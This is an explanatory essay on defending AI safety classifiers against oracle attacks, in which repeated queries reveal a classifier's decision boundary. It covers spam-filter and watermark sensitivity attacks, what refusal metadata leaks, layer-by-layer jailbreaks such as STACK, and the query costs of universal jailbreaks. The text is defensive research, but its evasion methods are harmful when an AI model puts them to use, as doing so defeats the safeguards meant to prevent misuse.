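# Limiting Query Access to AI Safety Classifiers

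## How repeated queries reveal a safety classifier's weaknesses

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether to block a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, as misuse. Companies that sell access to large language models run these classifiers alongside the main model, for instance to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who can send requests to the system can see which ones it blocks. By sending many requests with different wording, a person can find out what gets through, or can build a private copy of the classifier and study that. Querying a detector repeatedly to learn about it from its answers is called an oracle attack. Earlier detectors had the same problem, including watermark detectors, which check images and recordings for hidden ownership marks, from 1997, and spam filters in the early 2000s.

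### Where the classifier sits

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system with two classifiers around one main model. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after every token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Both classifiers are also language models, which the team trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

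An answer can look harmless on its own but harmful when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Their production version first runs a check that takes little compute on all traffic, using the main model's internal activations, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more. In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges as harmful, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. Many guard models cannot take the conversation history as context. When *Conf-Guard* (2026) compared methods for catching misuse spread over several turns, only two of the guard models tested had a design that allowed it.

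The main model is also trained to decline some requests itself, so a harmful request has to get past both the model and the classifiers. Anthropic tells developers that the model's refusals are distinct from the classifiers' blocks, although the developer's software receives both under the label "refusal".

### A spam filter as the running example

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on about half a million Hotmail messages. Each filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold *T*:

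block *x* if *w*·*x* > *T*

The messages whose total is exactly *T* form the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a classifier allows from those it blocks. An evasion is a harmful input that the classifier allows, which in this example is a spam message that reaches someone's inbox. For a language model, the worst kind is a universal jailbreak, a single evasion that works for many harmful requests.

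If the spammer has an account behind the filter, he can mail himself test messages and see which folder they land in. He never sees the total or the weights. This is label-only access, in which the user learns only whether an input was blocked, one bit per query. He can still use those bits to find words the filter counts as innocent. Suppose he has two messages that differ by a single word, and the filter blocks one and allows the other. The blocked one is probably close to the boundary, so he can add any other word to it and see whether the filter then allows the message. If it does, the filter counts the added word as innocent.

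Lowd and Meek measured how much the test messages helped the spammer. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam past each filter. The two filters have the same form, but their training sets the weights differently.

| Test messages sent | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,100 and 4,300 | 59 words | 20 words |
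| About 62,000 and 69,000 | 29 words | 9 words |

The filters were set to block 10% of harmless queries, a very high false positive rate. In a brief trial at 5%, they were even easier to evade.

Guessing without feedback worked badly by comparison. Adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reported that only 0.04% of messages padded with random words got through his own filter when the sender had no feedback. When a hidden image let the sender know which messages had been opened, sending 10,000 messages to one user was enough to find a small set of words that got spam through. His remedy was to cut off the feedback by disabling remote images. A mail provider can do that, but an AI company can't cut off feedback completely, because users expect an answer and can tell they were blocked when none arrives.

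The spammer can also train his own filter on his test messages and the real filter's verdicts. This filter is a surrogate, a model that an attacker uses to imitate the target classifier. He can search for evasions on it without sending anything, then send only the finished candidates to the real filter. Whether they work there depends on how well attacks found on one model work against another, which is called transfer.

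All of this is easy against a stateless classifier, which evaluates each query alone and so can't detect that one account has sent a thousand near-identical messages. A stateful classifier also uses earlier queries. An exchange classifier falls between the two. It uses everything in one conversation, but the user can remove that history by opening a new conversation, unless the operator keeps a record elsewhere.

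### Watermark detectors

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that an owner adds to an image or recording to recognise copies later. The owner's secret key determines the pattern, and a detector with the key outputs yes or no for whether a submitted file contains it.

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, give a simple version. Treat an image as a list *x* of pixel values. The owner draws a random pattern *w* of the same length, which serves as the secret, and publishes the marked image *x̃* = *x* + *w*. To test a file, the detector multiplies it pixel by pixel with *w*, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold *η*. For the marked image the sum is

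*x̃*·*w* = *x*·*w* + *w*·*w*

The first term tends to be small because a random pattern is unrelated to the picture. The second term is large and appears only when the picture contains the mark. So the detector is a weighted sum with a threshold, just like the spam filter, except that the owner drew the detector's weights at random, while the filter learned its weights from mail.

In watermarking, the attacker has a watermarked image and a working detector, perhaps inside a media player that enforces copy protection. He wants to remove the watermark without ruining the image. Watermarking researchers spent years studying how much he could achieve using only the detector's yes-or-no answers, beginning with the sensitivity attack, which finds the detector's decision boundary and measures its slope.

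### One problem or two

Quiring and colleagues argued that evading a classifier and removing a watermark by querying its detector are the same problem. Their reasoning goes in steps. Both systems take an input that one can write as a point in a space with many dimensions. Both cut that space into two regions. And in both cases the attacker looks for the smallest change *t* that carries his point across the cut:

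evasion: minimise *d*(*t*) subject to *f*(*x* + *t*) = "allowed"

removal: minimise *d*(*t*) subject to *g*(*x̃* + *t*) = "no mark"

Here *f* is the classifier, *g* is the watermark detector, and *d* measures how much the change spoils what the attacker wanted to keep. The two problems differ only in whether they use *f* or *g*, so a procedure that only submits inputs and reads one-bit answers can be used on either without modification. The same holds for copying, because someone who estimates a watermark pattern from the detector's answers and someone who trains a surrogate both want a function that disagrees with the original on as few inputs as possible.

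Watermarking research also supports the argument. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) describes a watermark detector as a two-class classifier with a secret key, and calls removing a watermark equivalent to evading a classifier when the attacker sees only its output labels. Furon had co-designed Broken Arrows, a well-known watermarking scheme. He and his coauthors found that a leading new attack on image classifiers closely resembled one that watermarking researchers already had.

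Experiments also suggest that methods carry over between watermarking and machine learning in both directions. In the peer-reviewed version of *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the Broken Arrows watermark detector, using 40,000 images, half of them marked. They then searched the network for small changes that hid the mark and checked the results against the real detector. The method removed the mark from all 250 test images with little visible damage. They also used a metadetector, a watermarking defense that monitors the stream of queries for signs of an oracle attack, to protect a decision tree. It stopped an attacker from copying more than a fifth of the tree, though attackers who mixed other queries in with their probes often copied more.

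I take the equivalence to be right as far as it goes.

It concerns the form of the problem and doesn't show how many queries an attacker needs. The experiments used images and small tables of data, the largest with 1,599 rows, but no text. Text is harder to handle because a sentence has no pixels to adjust slightly and *d* is no longer a simple distance. A misuser also wants the answer to stay useful, and Cunningham and colleagues give some idea of how much usefulness an attack can lose. Two attacks on the earlier kind of safeguard cut the main model's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32% and 49%.

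### Where the two problems part

A watermark's defender chooses the pattern the detector looks for and, within limits, the shape of the boundary, and she can use a new key for her next batch of images. The defender of a safety classifier controls neither the harmful request nor its wording, and no key decides which requests are dangerous. Quiring and colleagues acknowledged part of this difference in 2018. They wrote that a learned boundary has to fit existing data, whereas a watermark designer has more freedom, so defences that introduce a completely new boundary do not necessarily carry over. An attacker trying to remove a watermark also has to start with one marked image and end up with something that looks like it, while someone misusing an AI model writes the request himself and can drop it for an entirely different phrasing.

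Misses by a safety classifier also do more harm than misses by a watermark detector. A pirate whose test image comes back "no mark" gains only a clean copy of a picture he already had. A harmful request that gets past a safety classifier may be answered immediately, so a successful test can itself do the harm. An output classifier can limit the damage by stopping the answer partway, if the software around it works. During Anthropic's bounty programme for an early version of its classifiers, an error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. The harm from a single miss depends on the subject. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks because, they argue, a non-expert attempting a complex process needs many reliable answers and gets little from one.

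Ordinary traffic can also look like probing. Watermarking researchers could treat a long run of near-identical files as suspicious, since honest users of a detector have little reason to send one, but honest users of a language model routinely send near-identical requests. They rephrase a question that went badly, or run one template over thousands of documents. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* explains how to resend a refused request to another Claude model, so well-built software will send an identical request right after a block. Blocks are also common in absolute terms. At a rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges yield 500 of them, and a defender who wants to treat blocks as signs of probing has to separate the attackers from everyone else who was blocked.

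### Raising the cost of learning

An attacker can learn something from each answer the service gives. A defender's realistic goal is to make that learning take more queries, time, money and risk of exposure than the attacker's potential gain justifies. Lowd and Meek give the example of a spammer testing a filter. Sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million messages past the filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

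Anthropic's tests of its safeguards also show how many queries an evasion takes. Paid testers found 13 serious evasions of the earlier input-and-output system in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. Against the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues counted two in 226,000, or about one in 113,000. The second estimate is shaky because it rests on only two evasions, but queries per evasion is the right kind of measure.

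Keeping the classifier's weights private helps with this, and Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their system for that reason, but privacy is a weak defence by itself. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered an attacker who does not know the weights but has one blocked example, one allowed example and the ability to send queries. He can succeed without reconstructing the classifier if he finds an allowed input that serves his purposes nearly as well as the one he first wanted to send. Lowd and Meek studied weighted-sum classifiers over features that are either present or absent, and counted every feature change equally. They proved that the attacker can find an allowed input that requires at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. He can do this while much about the classifier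 remains hidden from him. In the same setting, finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method always does it in polynomial time.

A watermarking scheme's algorithm can be public while its key stays secret. In the last round of a public contest to break the Broken Arrows watermarking scheme, the organisers published the algorithm, because a good scheme should remain secure as long as the key is hidden. A safety classifier has no such key. The secret is its behaviour, and every user sees some of it.

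Attackers also start with some knowledge of the classifier. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review of attacks on machine learning, point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and so roughly what data it was trained on. They also describe how defenders tried to hide the internal signals that attackers use to craft evasions, and how attackers got around this by using surrogates. In the spam example, the 149-word list used against the maximum entropy filter came from public collections of text and required no test messages. If a provider had somehow prevented every test, the spammer would have needed 149 words instead of 9, but half of the blocked spam would still have reached the inbox.

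## Decide what each answer reveals

The operator of the spam filter revealed one bit per test message, but operators of AI systems often reveal more. When a classifier blocks a request sent through Anthropic's programming interface (API), the response gives the policy area concerned, a sentence of explanation and a count of the tokens used. If the developer has set up a second attempt on another model, the response also names the model that answered. Honest developers use all of this information, but someone testing the classifier can use it too. To limit what users learn, a defender must first list everything they can see.

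### Making the list

Sending requests and recording what comes back works better than starting from the documentation, which leaves out things nobody thought of as output, such as timing. The defender prepares a batch of requests whose outcomes she already knows. Some pass every layer, some are blocked by the input classifier, some are cut off partway through the answer, and some are declined by the main model itself. She sends each request many times from an ordinary account, through every route customers have: the app, the API with and without streaming, and any cloud reseller. She records the text, every field in the response, the time to the first and last words, the token counts, the amount billed, and any later change in how the service treats the account.

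Then she compares groups that ought to look alike. If users shouldn't be able to tell which layer blocked them, she can train a simple model to guess the layer from the recorded fields. If the model guesses better than chance on new requests, there is a leak, and the fields it relies on show her where the leak is.

She should repeat the test after every change to the product, including changes that seem unrelated to safety. Anthropic currently charges for a request blocked before any output if the block concerns biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not if it concerns hacking. If an operator hid the category of a block but kept a billing rule like this, the invoice would still partly reveal the category.

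| What the user sees | What an attacker learns | What harmless users lose without it | When to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Whether a change helped, even if the request stays blocked | Little in a chat product; customers of a moderation service can't set their own threshold | Always, if the classifier guards against serious misuse |
| Policy category | Which subject the classifier objected to | A hint about what to change; developers can't choose a suitable fallback | When categories are narrow enough to point to particular content |
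| Written explanation | Possibly, which part of the request mattered | The reason for the block | Replace it with one fixed text per policy area |
| Component that blocked | Which layer to work on next | A way to tell a filter's mistake from the model's own refusal | Whenever there is more than one layer |
| Response time | Which layer acted, or that an allowed request needed a second check | Fast refusals | When the test above can separate the cases |
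| Point where the answer stops | Roughly which passage caused the block | Answers that appear as the model writes them | For accounts or subjects already under suspicion |
| Fallback to another model | That a classifier flagged the request | Knowledge of which model answered | Almost never |
| Warning or account block | That the operator has noticed the account | A chance to correct course or find an abusive customer | Keep it, but don't tie it to a single request |
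| Separate moderation service | Verdicts obtained outside the guarded product | A cheap filter for developers | Whenever it runs the same classifier or a close relative |

Scores give away the most. If the spammer could see the filter's total, he could send a message *x*, send it again with word *i* added, and subtract:

(*w*·*x* + *w*ᵢ) − *w*·*x* = *w*ᵢ

If a filter adds up word weights and returns the score, an attacker can work out the exact weight of each word. Learning *n* weights takes *n* + 1 messages, even if the filter blocks every one of them. If the filter returns only verdicts, he learns only whether a word pushes a message that is already near the boundary across it. A language-model classifier isn't a weighted sum, but its score would still show whether a rewording had helped.

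Broad categories seem worth keeping because they are less dangerous and useful to developers. A response with *k* distinguishable outcomes carries at most log₂ *k* bits. Anthropic has five named categories and leaves some blocks without one, so counting "allowed" there are seven outcomes, which carry at most 2.8 bits. In practice a response reveals much less, because someone who asks about viruses already expects a biology block. The category helps developers decide how to respond to a block. For instance, a block for extracting the model's reasoning has no recommended fallback, so the developer has to change the prompt instead of resending it.

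Explanations matter to users, though the wording may matter more than the detail. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 chatbot responses, from flat refusals to full answers. General answers that withheld the specifics cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, while the user's supposed motive had a negligible effect. A fixed message can therefore be polite and mention the policy area without commenting on the particular request. A reference number can replace any further detail, because it reveals nothing about the decision boundary and support staff can use it to look up the reason. Anthropic already asks developers to quote the request's ID when they contact support about a persistent block.

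The timing of an answer also reveals information, and this is harder to prevent. OpenAI warns users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that an extra check can delay an answer, which then continues if it is safe to provide. Users can thus see a prompt answer, a late answer or no answer. A late answer suggests that the request looked suspicious but passed, which gives the user a crude score. The obvious remedy is to delay every answer, but all users would then notice the slower service.

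OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a compromise for hiding the point where an answer stops. OpenAI withholds the whole answer from users who may be violating its policies until the check is complete, and shows them no tokens if the check fails. Other users still get streamed answers. However, removing the partial text does not always hide the stopping point. When a developer has turned streaming off and a fallback model takes over partway through an answer, Anthropic omits the first model's unfinished text but still lists how many tokens it wrote, because the customer pays for them.

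### Which layer blocked the request

An attacker who knows which layer blocked a query can work on defeating the layers one at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested how much this knowledge helps. They put an input classifier and an output classifier around an open-weight model and tested them with unambiguously harmful requests. They set the classifiers to block 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high, so the conditions favoured the defender. The best existing attack they tried succeeded on 0% of the harmful requests. Their own attack, which used knowledge of which layer had blocked each query, succeeded on 71% and took 507 hours of computing on H100 chips to prepare. A version prepared on a surrogate, without that knowledge, succeeded on 33% and took 15 hours. They also found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of two deployed models,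 Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

The attack behind the 33% figure sent the target up to 40 queries for each harmful request, and the researchers had picked the most promising candidates by trying them on the target's individual classifiers. The figure therefore doesn't show what an attacker can do with no queries, although McKenzie and colleagues presented it as early evidence that an attack needs no access to its target. The drop from 71% to 33% also doesn't measure the value of hiding the layer, because the two attacks differed in other ways and the 71% was the best of four runs. An attacker who faced uniform refusals and kept querying anyway would presumably do better than 33%.

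The recommendations are still sensible. McKenzie and colleagues advise operators to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a classifier has blocked the request. To hide timing, they suggest running each query through every layer even after an early one has flagged it. This uses extra compute only on blocked traffic. Finishing the blocked answers would add very little compute for a classifier that flags as rarely as Cunningham and colleagues' does, but more for a service that blocks several percent of its traffic.

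Attacks prepared elsewhere are harder to prevent. To guard against them, operators should keep the classifier and closely related models out of open-weight releases and moderation services, and train the classifier on private data or start from a model that isn't public. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes a free moderation service for developers. Such a service is useful, but it is safe in this respect only if it differs enough from the classifier that protects the main product.

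McKenzie and colleagues tested only output classifiers that read finished answers. They expect their surrogate-based attack to fail against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it. But streaming can show users the start of a harmful answer before the classifier acts.

Harmless users lose something when all refusals look alike. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), adding an input filter to a model raised refusals of 250 harmless prompts from 3 to 27, and the model itself accounted for only 3 of the 27. A user who can't tell that a filter was at fault may conclude that the model won't discuss the subject, instead of rephrasing the prompt or complaining. Developers lose more, because their software has to recognise a classifier's block before it can automatically retry the prompt on another model. The operator could run the retries instead, but would then have to decide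 whether to tell users which model had answered.

### One bit is still enough

A defender can return only the verdict, and watermarking researchers have tried an unusually strict version of this. An ordinary watermark detector contains the secret pattern, so anyone who takes the detector apart can subtract the pattern from the image. Around 2000, researchers began to design zero-knowledge detectors, which let an owner prove that an image carries her mark without revealing the pattern or the strength of the match.

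Adelsbach and Sadeghi published one such protocol in 2001. In simplified form, the owner first publishes a commitment *C*(*w*ᵢ) to each number in her pattern. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: she can't change the number inside, and nobody else can read it. With a suitable kind of commitment, other people can do arithmetic on the sealed numbers. Given an image with pixel values *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, anyone can compute

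*C*(*w*₁)^*y*₁ × … × *C*(*w*ₙ)^*y*ₙ = *C*(*w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ) = *C*(*w*·*y*)

which is a sealed version of the detector's sum. The owner then proves, without opening it, that the number inside is at least the threshold *η*. The other party ends up convinced that the image carries the mark and learns nothing about *w* or about how far the sum exceeded the threshold.

"Zero knowledge" means that the other party sees nothing during the proof that he couldn't have produced himself if someone had told him the verdict. This protects the secret from anyone who inspects the detector, but it doesn't hide the verdict. The sensitivity attack uses only the verdicts from repeated queries, so it removes the watermark just as it would with an ordinary detector.

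Hiding a safety classifier's scores, layers and timings reduces what an attacker learns from each query, but the verdict still reveals something. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only the verdict to get past a spam filter. To reveal less, the operator has to hide the verdict as well.

### Silent limits on Claude Fable 5

An operator can hide the classifier's verdict by giving flagged users an answer that looks normal. The operator can either pass the request to a weaker model without telling the user, which is called silent fallback, or keep the same model and make it less useful. Anthropic chose the second method for one group of requests in June 2026 and abandoned it within two days.

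Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with new classifiers because of the model's skill in hacking and biology. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers three kinds of flagged request, all rerouted to the older Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. The system card, a technical document published alongside the model, described a fourth kind, requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted it on his blog the day after the release. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or using lightly retrained weights. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them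 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

| Flagged subject | At launch, June 9 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Opus 4.8, with notice | Unchanged |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8, with notice | Opus 5, with notice; narrower classifier from August |
| Distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor) | Opus 4.8, with notice | Still visible to the user |
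| Frontier model development | Fable 5, limited without notice | An Opus model, with notice, announced June 11 |

These rules apply to Anthropic's apps. In the API, a flagged request fails and returns a reason unless the developer has opted in to a fallback, according to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Anthropic gave its security argument for hiding the safeguard when it withdrew the policy. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, the company's account for developers, explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Attackers who can see the classifier's verdicts can search for gaps, so the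 classifier needs a margin around the harmful requests, and harmless requests fall inside that margin. Hiding the verdicts allows a thinner margin. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives for a while, which meant that some users would have harmless requests flagged because others had demanded notice.

Not telling users when the classifier has weakened an answer hides less from those who can check the answer. Someone who asks for faster training code can run it and compare it with another model's, then guess whether the classifier flagged his request. If he guesses correctly 70% of the time and his errors are independent, each query gives him about 0.12 bits instead of one, so he needs roughly eight times as many queries to learn the same amount. Someone who asks for a laboratory procedure can't test it as easily, so he learns less from each query.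 But honest users who can't detect a weakened answer are also the most likely to rely on it.

Silent fallback also leaks information, because token counts can reveal that a different model answered. In an example in Anthropic's API documentation, the same request counts as 535 input tokens on Fable 5 and 412 on Opus 4.8. To hide the switch, the operator would have to falsify the usage record.

The objection about wasted work came from people who build ordinary products. Ready, who trains small ranking models for his own travel app, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that if Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction was responsible. He would lose a minute to a visible block but could spend days debugging because of a hidden one.

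Users also have to know about a mistaken flag before they can report it in any of the several ways ClaudeDevs listed. Without such reports, the operator loses a check on her estimate of the false positive rate. Users could spot many mistakes by Fable 5's visible classifiers. For example, a writer at Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. If Anthropic had applied the biology limits without telling users, outsiders would have had little basis for complaining that they were too broad.

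The policy also raised concerns about trust. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions from researchers and policy experts. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Notifying users of the restriction doesn't address that objection. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

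Hidden limits also interfere with safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software can record the category of a block and rerun the request on a fallback model. If a hidden limit weakens the answer instead, the software has no block to record. The model scores lower, and an evaluator could underestimate what it can do without the limits.

Zheng and colleagues' study is weak evidence for the silent approach. Participants preferred vague answers that contained no explicit refusal, but they were rating prepared replies to everyday questions immediately after reading them, and none of their own work depended on the replies.

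For frontier model development, silently weakening answers looks like a poor choice. Many of the users could test the answers they got, so the silence hid less than it seemed to, and it did a lot of damage to trust. The case for it is stronger when an operator has already established, by human review, that an account belongs to an attacker, because few harmless users would then receive weakened answers. A classifier's output on a single request is much weaker grounds for doing so.

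Anthropic has since turned to a different deterrent. It shows users the block and, in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, charges for the blocked request even when the model writes nothing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Attackers can still learn whether a request was blocked.

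## Estimate how many queries an evasion costs

An operator who returns only the classifier's verdict still reveals up to one bit per query. To judge whether that is too much, the operator needs to know how many queries an attacker needs to learn something useful. Watermarking researchers have derived an exact formula for their simplest detector. Nobody has one for safety classifiers, so the best figures come from counting the queries used in attacks on real systems.

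### The sensitivity attack

The simplest watermark detector returns yes for an image *x* if *w*·*x* exceeds *η*. The attacker has one marked image and wants to learn the secret pattern *w* so that he can subtract it. At first, changing a single pixel teaches him nothing, because *w*·*x* is so far above *η* that the detector still returns yes.

He therefore moves to the decision boundary. He fades the image towards plain grey until the answer changes to no, then keeps halving the gap between the last yes and the first no. After about twenty queries he has an image *y* whose sum is almost exactly *η*, and now a tiny change can tip the verdict. If he brightens pixel *i* by one unit, the sum becomes

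*w*·*y* + *w*ᵢ ≈ *η* + *w*ᵢ

and the detector answers yes if *w*ᵢ is positive and no if it is negative. That one answer gives him the sign of one number in the secret pattern.

To get the number's size as well, he measures how far he has to go to undo the change. He picks a fixed direction *u*, such as the line from *y* towards grey, and moves the altered image forwards or backwards along it until the verdict flips. If the flip comes at distance *s*ᵢ, then

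*η* + *w*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*u*·*w*) = *η*, so *s*ᵢ = −*w*ᵢ / (*u*·*w*)

He doesn't know *u*·*w*, but it is the same for every pixel. If one pixel needs four steps forwards and another needs two steps backwards, the first pixel's weight is twice the size of the second's and has the opposite sign. The full list of distances is therefore a copy of the secret pattern at an unknown scale. He doesn't need to know the scale, because he can subtract the copy at increasing strength until the detector returns no. Cox and Linnartz introduced this sensitivity attack in 1997.

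In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin calculate how many queries an attack takes. An attacker who makes *L* measurements with *K* queries each sends *KL* queries in total. Each query halves the interval that contains the measured value, so *K* queries shrink an interval of width *A* to 2^−*K* × *A*. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 components, and measuring each to one part in 1,024 takes ten queries, or about 100,000 in total. Using many more queries per component is pointless because a real detector rounds its numbers, so the attacker ends up measuring the rounding.

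The attacker could not learn the same thing with fewer queries, however he chose them. If each of 10,000 components can take 1,024 values, there are 1,024^10,000 = 2^100,000 possible patterns. The attacker has only the detector's yes-or-no answers to go on, and *Q* answers can form at most 2^*Q* different sequences, so he needs *Q* ≥ 100,000 to tell all the patterns apart. The sensitivity attack matches this lower bound almost exactly. *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006) reports that the number of queries also grows in proportion to the size of the signal for many detectors more complicated than a weighted sum.

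The count assumes that each answer is worth a whole bit, which is true only if the attacker can't guess it in advance. When an answer is "allowed" with probability *p*, it carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A label carries an average of one bit of information at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.011 bits at *p* = 0.001. An attacker whose attempts fail 999 times in 1,000 therefore learns about ninety times more slowly than one whose attempts succeed half the time. Much of a strong safety classifier's protection against label-only attacks comes from this slow learning, and that protection lasts only until the attacker can find queries whose outcome is uncertain.

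### A single evasion can cost far less

The lower bound applies to an attacker who wants to recover the whole pattern. Most attackers want just one clean image, and a rough estimate of *w* is enough for that.

If the attacker stops after learning the sign of the pattern at each pixel, he needs one query per pixel. When the owner has drawn the pattern from a normal distribution, the list of signs points in roughly the same direction as the pattern (the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.8). Subtracting the signs removes the mark and changes the image by about 25% more than the smallest change that would remove it. If he tests only *m* of the *n* pixels and leaves the rest alone, he needs a change about 1.25 × √(*n*/*m*) times the smallest one.

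| Queries | What the attacker measures | Size of the change, relative to the smallest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Every pixel, to one part in 1,024 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | The sign of every pixel | 1.25 |
| 2,500 | The sign of one pixel in four | 2.5 |
| 100 | The sign of one pixel in a hundred | 12.5 |

So a thousandth of the queries still produces an evasion, though a much worse one. Any estimate of how many queries an evasion takes needs to specify how good the result must be.

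In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) found the same trade-off with real images. BOWS ("Break Our Watermarking System") invited people to remove the watermarks from three pictures while keeping a quality score above 30 decibels. Westfeld removed the mark from a picture of a strawberry by changing only three coefficients, numbers that give the strength of a wave pattern within a small block of the picture. The damage was obvious, but the score of 42.6 still beat the winning team's for that picture. He used almost all his queries to reduce this damage, reaching 49.0 about 2,500 queries later and 60.7 after about 100,000, with no pixel off by more than a few shades of grey. Measuring all 49,152 coefficients that the mark could occupy, at ten queries each, would have taken nearly half a million queries.

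Westfeld's first attempt had failed because the detector's boundary wasn't flat. Of the 4,096 coefficients he tested, 308 removed the mark whether he raised or lowered them. If the boundary were flat, one of those two changes would have moved the image deeper into the "yes" side. Westfeld suspected that a component of the detector was in effect randomising the boundary. A language-model classifier's boundary is certainly not flat either, so multiplying the number of components by the queries for each doesn't reliably estimate how many queries it takes to evade the classifier.

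There may be no useful minimum number of queries needed to evade a safety classifier. Someone misusing an AI model needs only one wording that gets past the classifier and still draws a usable answer. If a fraction *q* of the wordings he might try would work, trying them at random takes 1/*q* queries on average, however complicated the classifier's boundary is, and he might succeed with the first. A defender can make *q* very small, but she can't prove that it is small because she would have to know every wording an attacker might think of. She can measure how many queries good attackers actually need, which gives her an upper limit on the minimum.

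### How the cost fell for image classifiers

Such upper limits tend to fall as attacks improve. Maho and colleagues traced the figures for label-only attacks on image classifiers up to 2020. One of the first attacks needed around a million queries for one image. Later ones needed tens of thousands, then a few thousand, and Maho and colleagues aimed for a few hundred to a thousand with their own. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) addresses the harder task of making the classifier give one particular wrong label. Its attack needed 251 queries on average to close 60% of the distance to the original image, compared with 845 for the next fastest. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) presents an attack designed for budgets below 100 queries.

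Part of this fall comes from researchers counting different things as success. One attack took around a million queries in Maho and colleagues' history. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) accepted a larger change to the image and reports a median of 4,555 queries for the same attack. The best attack in that comparison took 328, under a different measure of change. Even so, a typical input to these classifiers has about 150,000 components, so that attack sent about one query for every 460 components, while the sensitivity attack needs at least one query per component just to get the signs.

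The difference arises because a trained image classifier reacts to neighbouring pixels in similar ways, so attackers can test whole regions at once. A watermark owner draws each component at random, so learning one doesn't help an attacker predict the next. Attackers on image classifiers also don't need the right sign for every pixel. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that getting the signs right for the most influential 20–30% is enough to succeed more than 70% of the time.

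These numbers don't carry over to text. But in these experiments, better attacks cut the number of queries needed by a factor of roughly a thousand, even though the classifiers were no weaker. An operator who sets her limits just below what the most efficient known attack on her classifier needs should expect someone to publish a more efficient one.

### What it cost to evade deployed safeguards

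On February 17, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first published success of an automated label-only attack against the strongest language-model safeguards. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that the attack produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using about 660,000 queries and $330, and another against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 using about 800,000 queries and $210.

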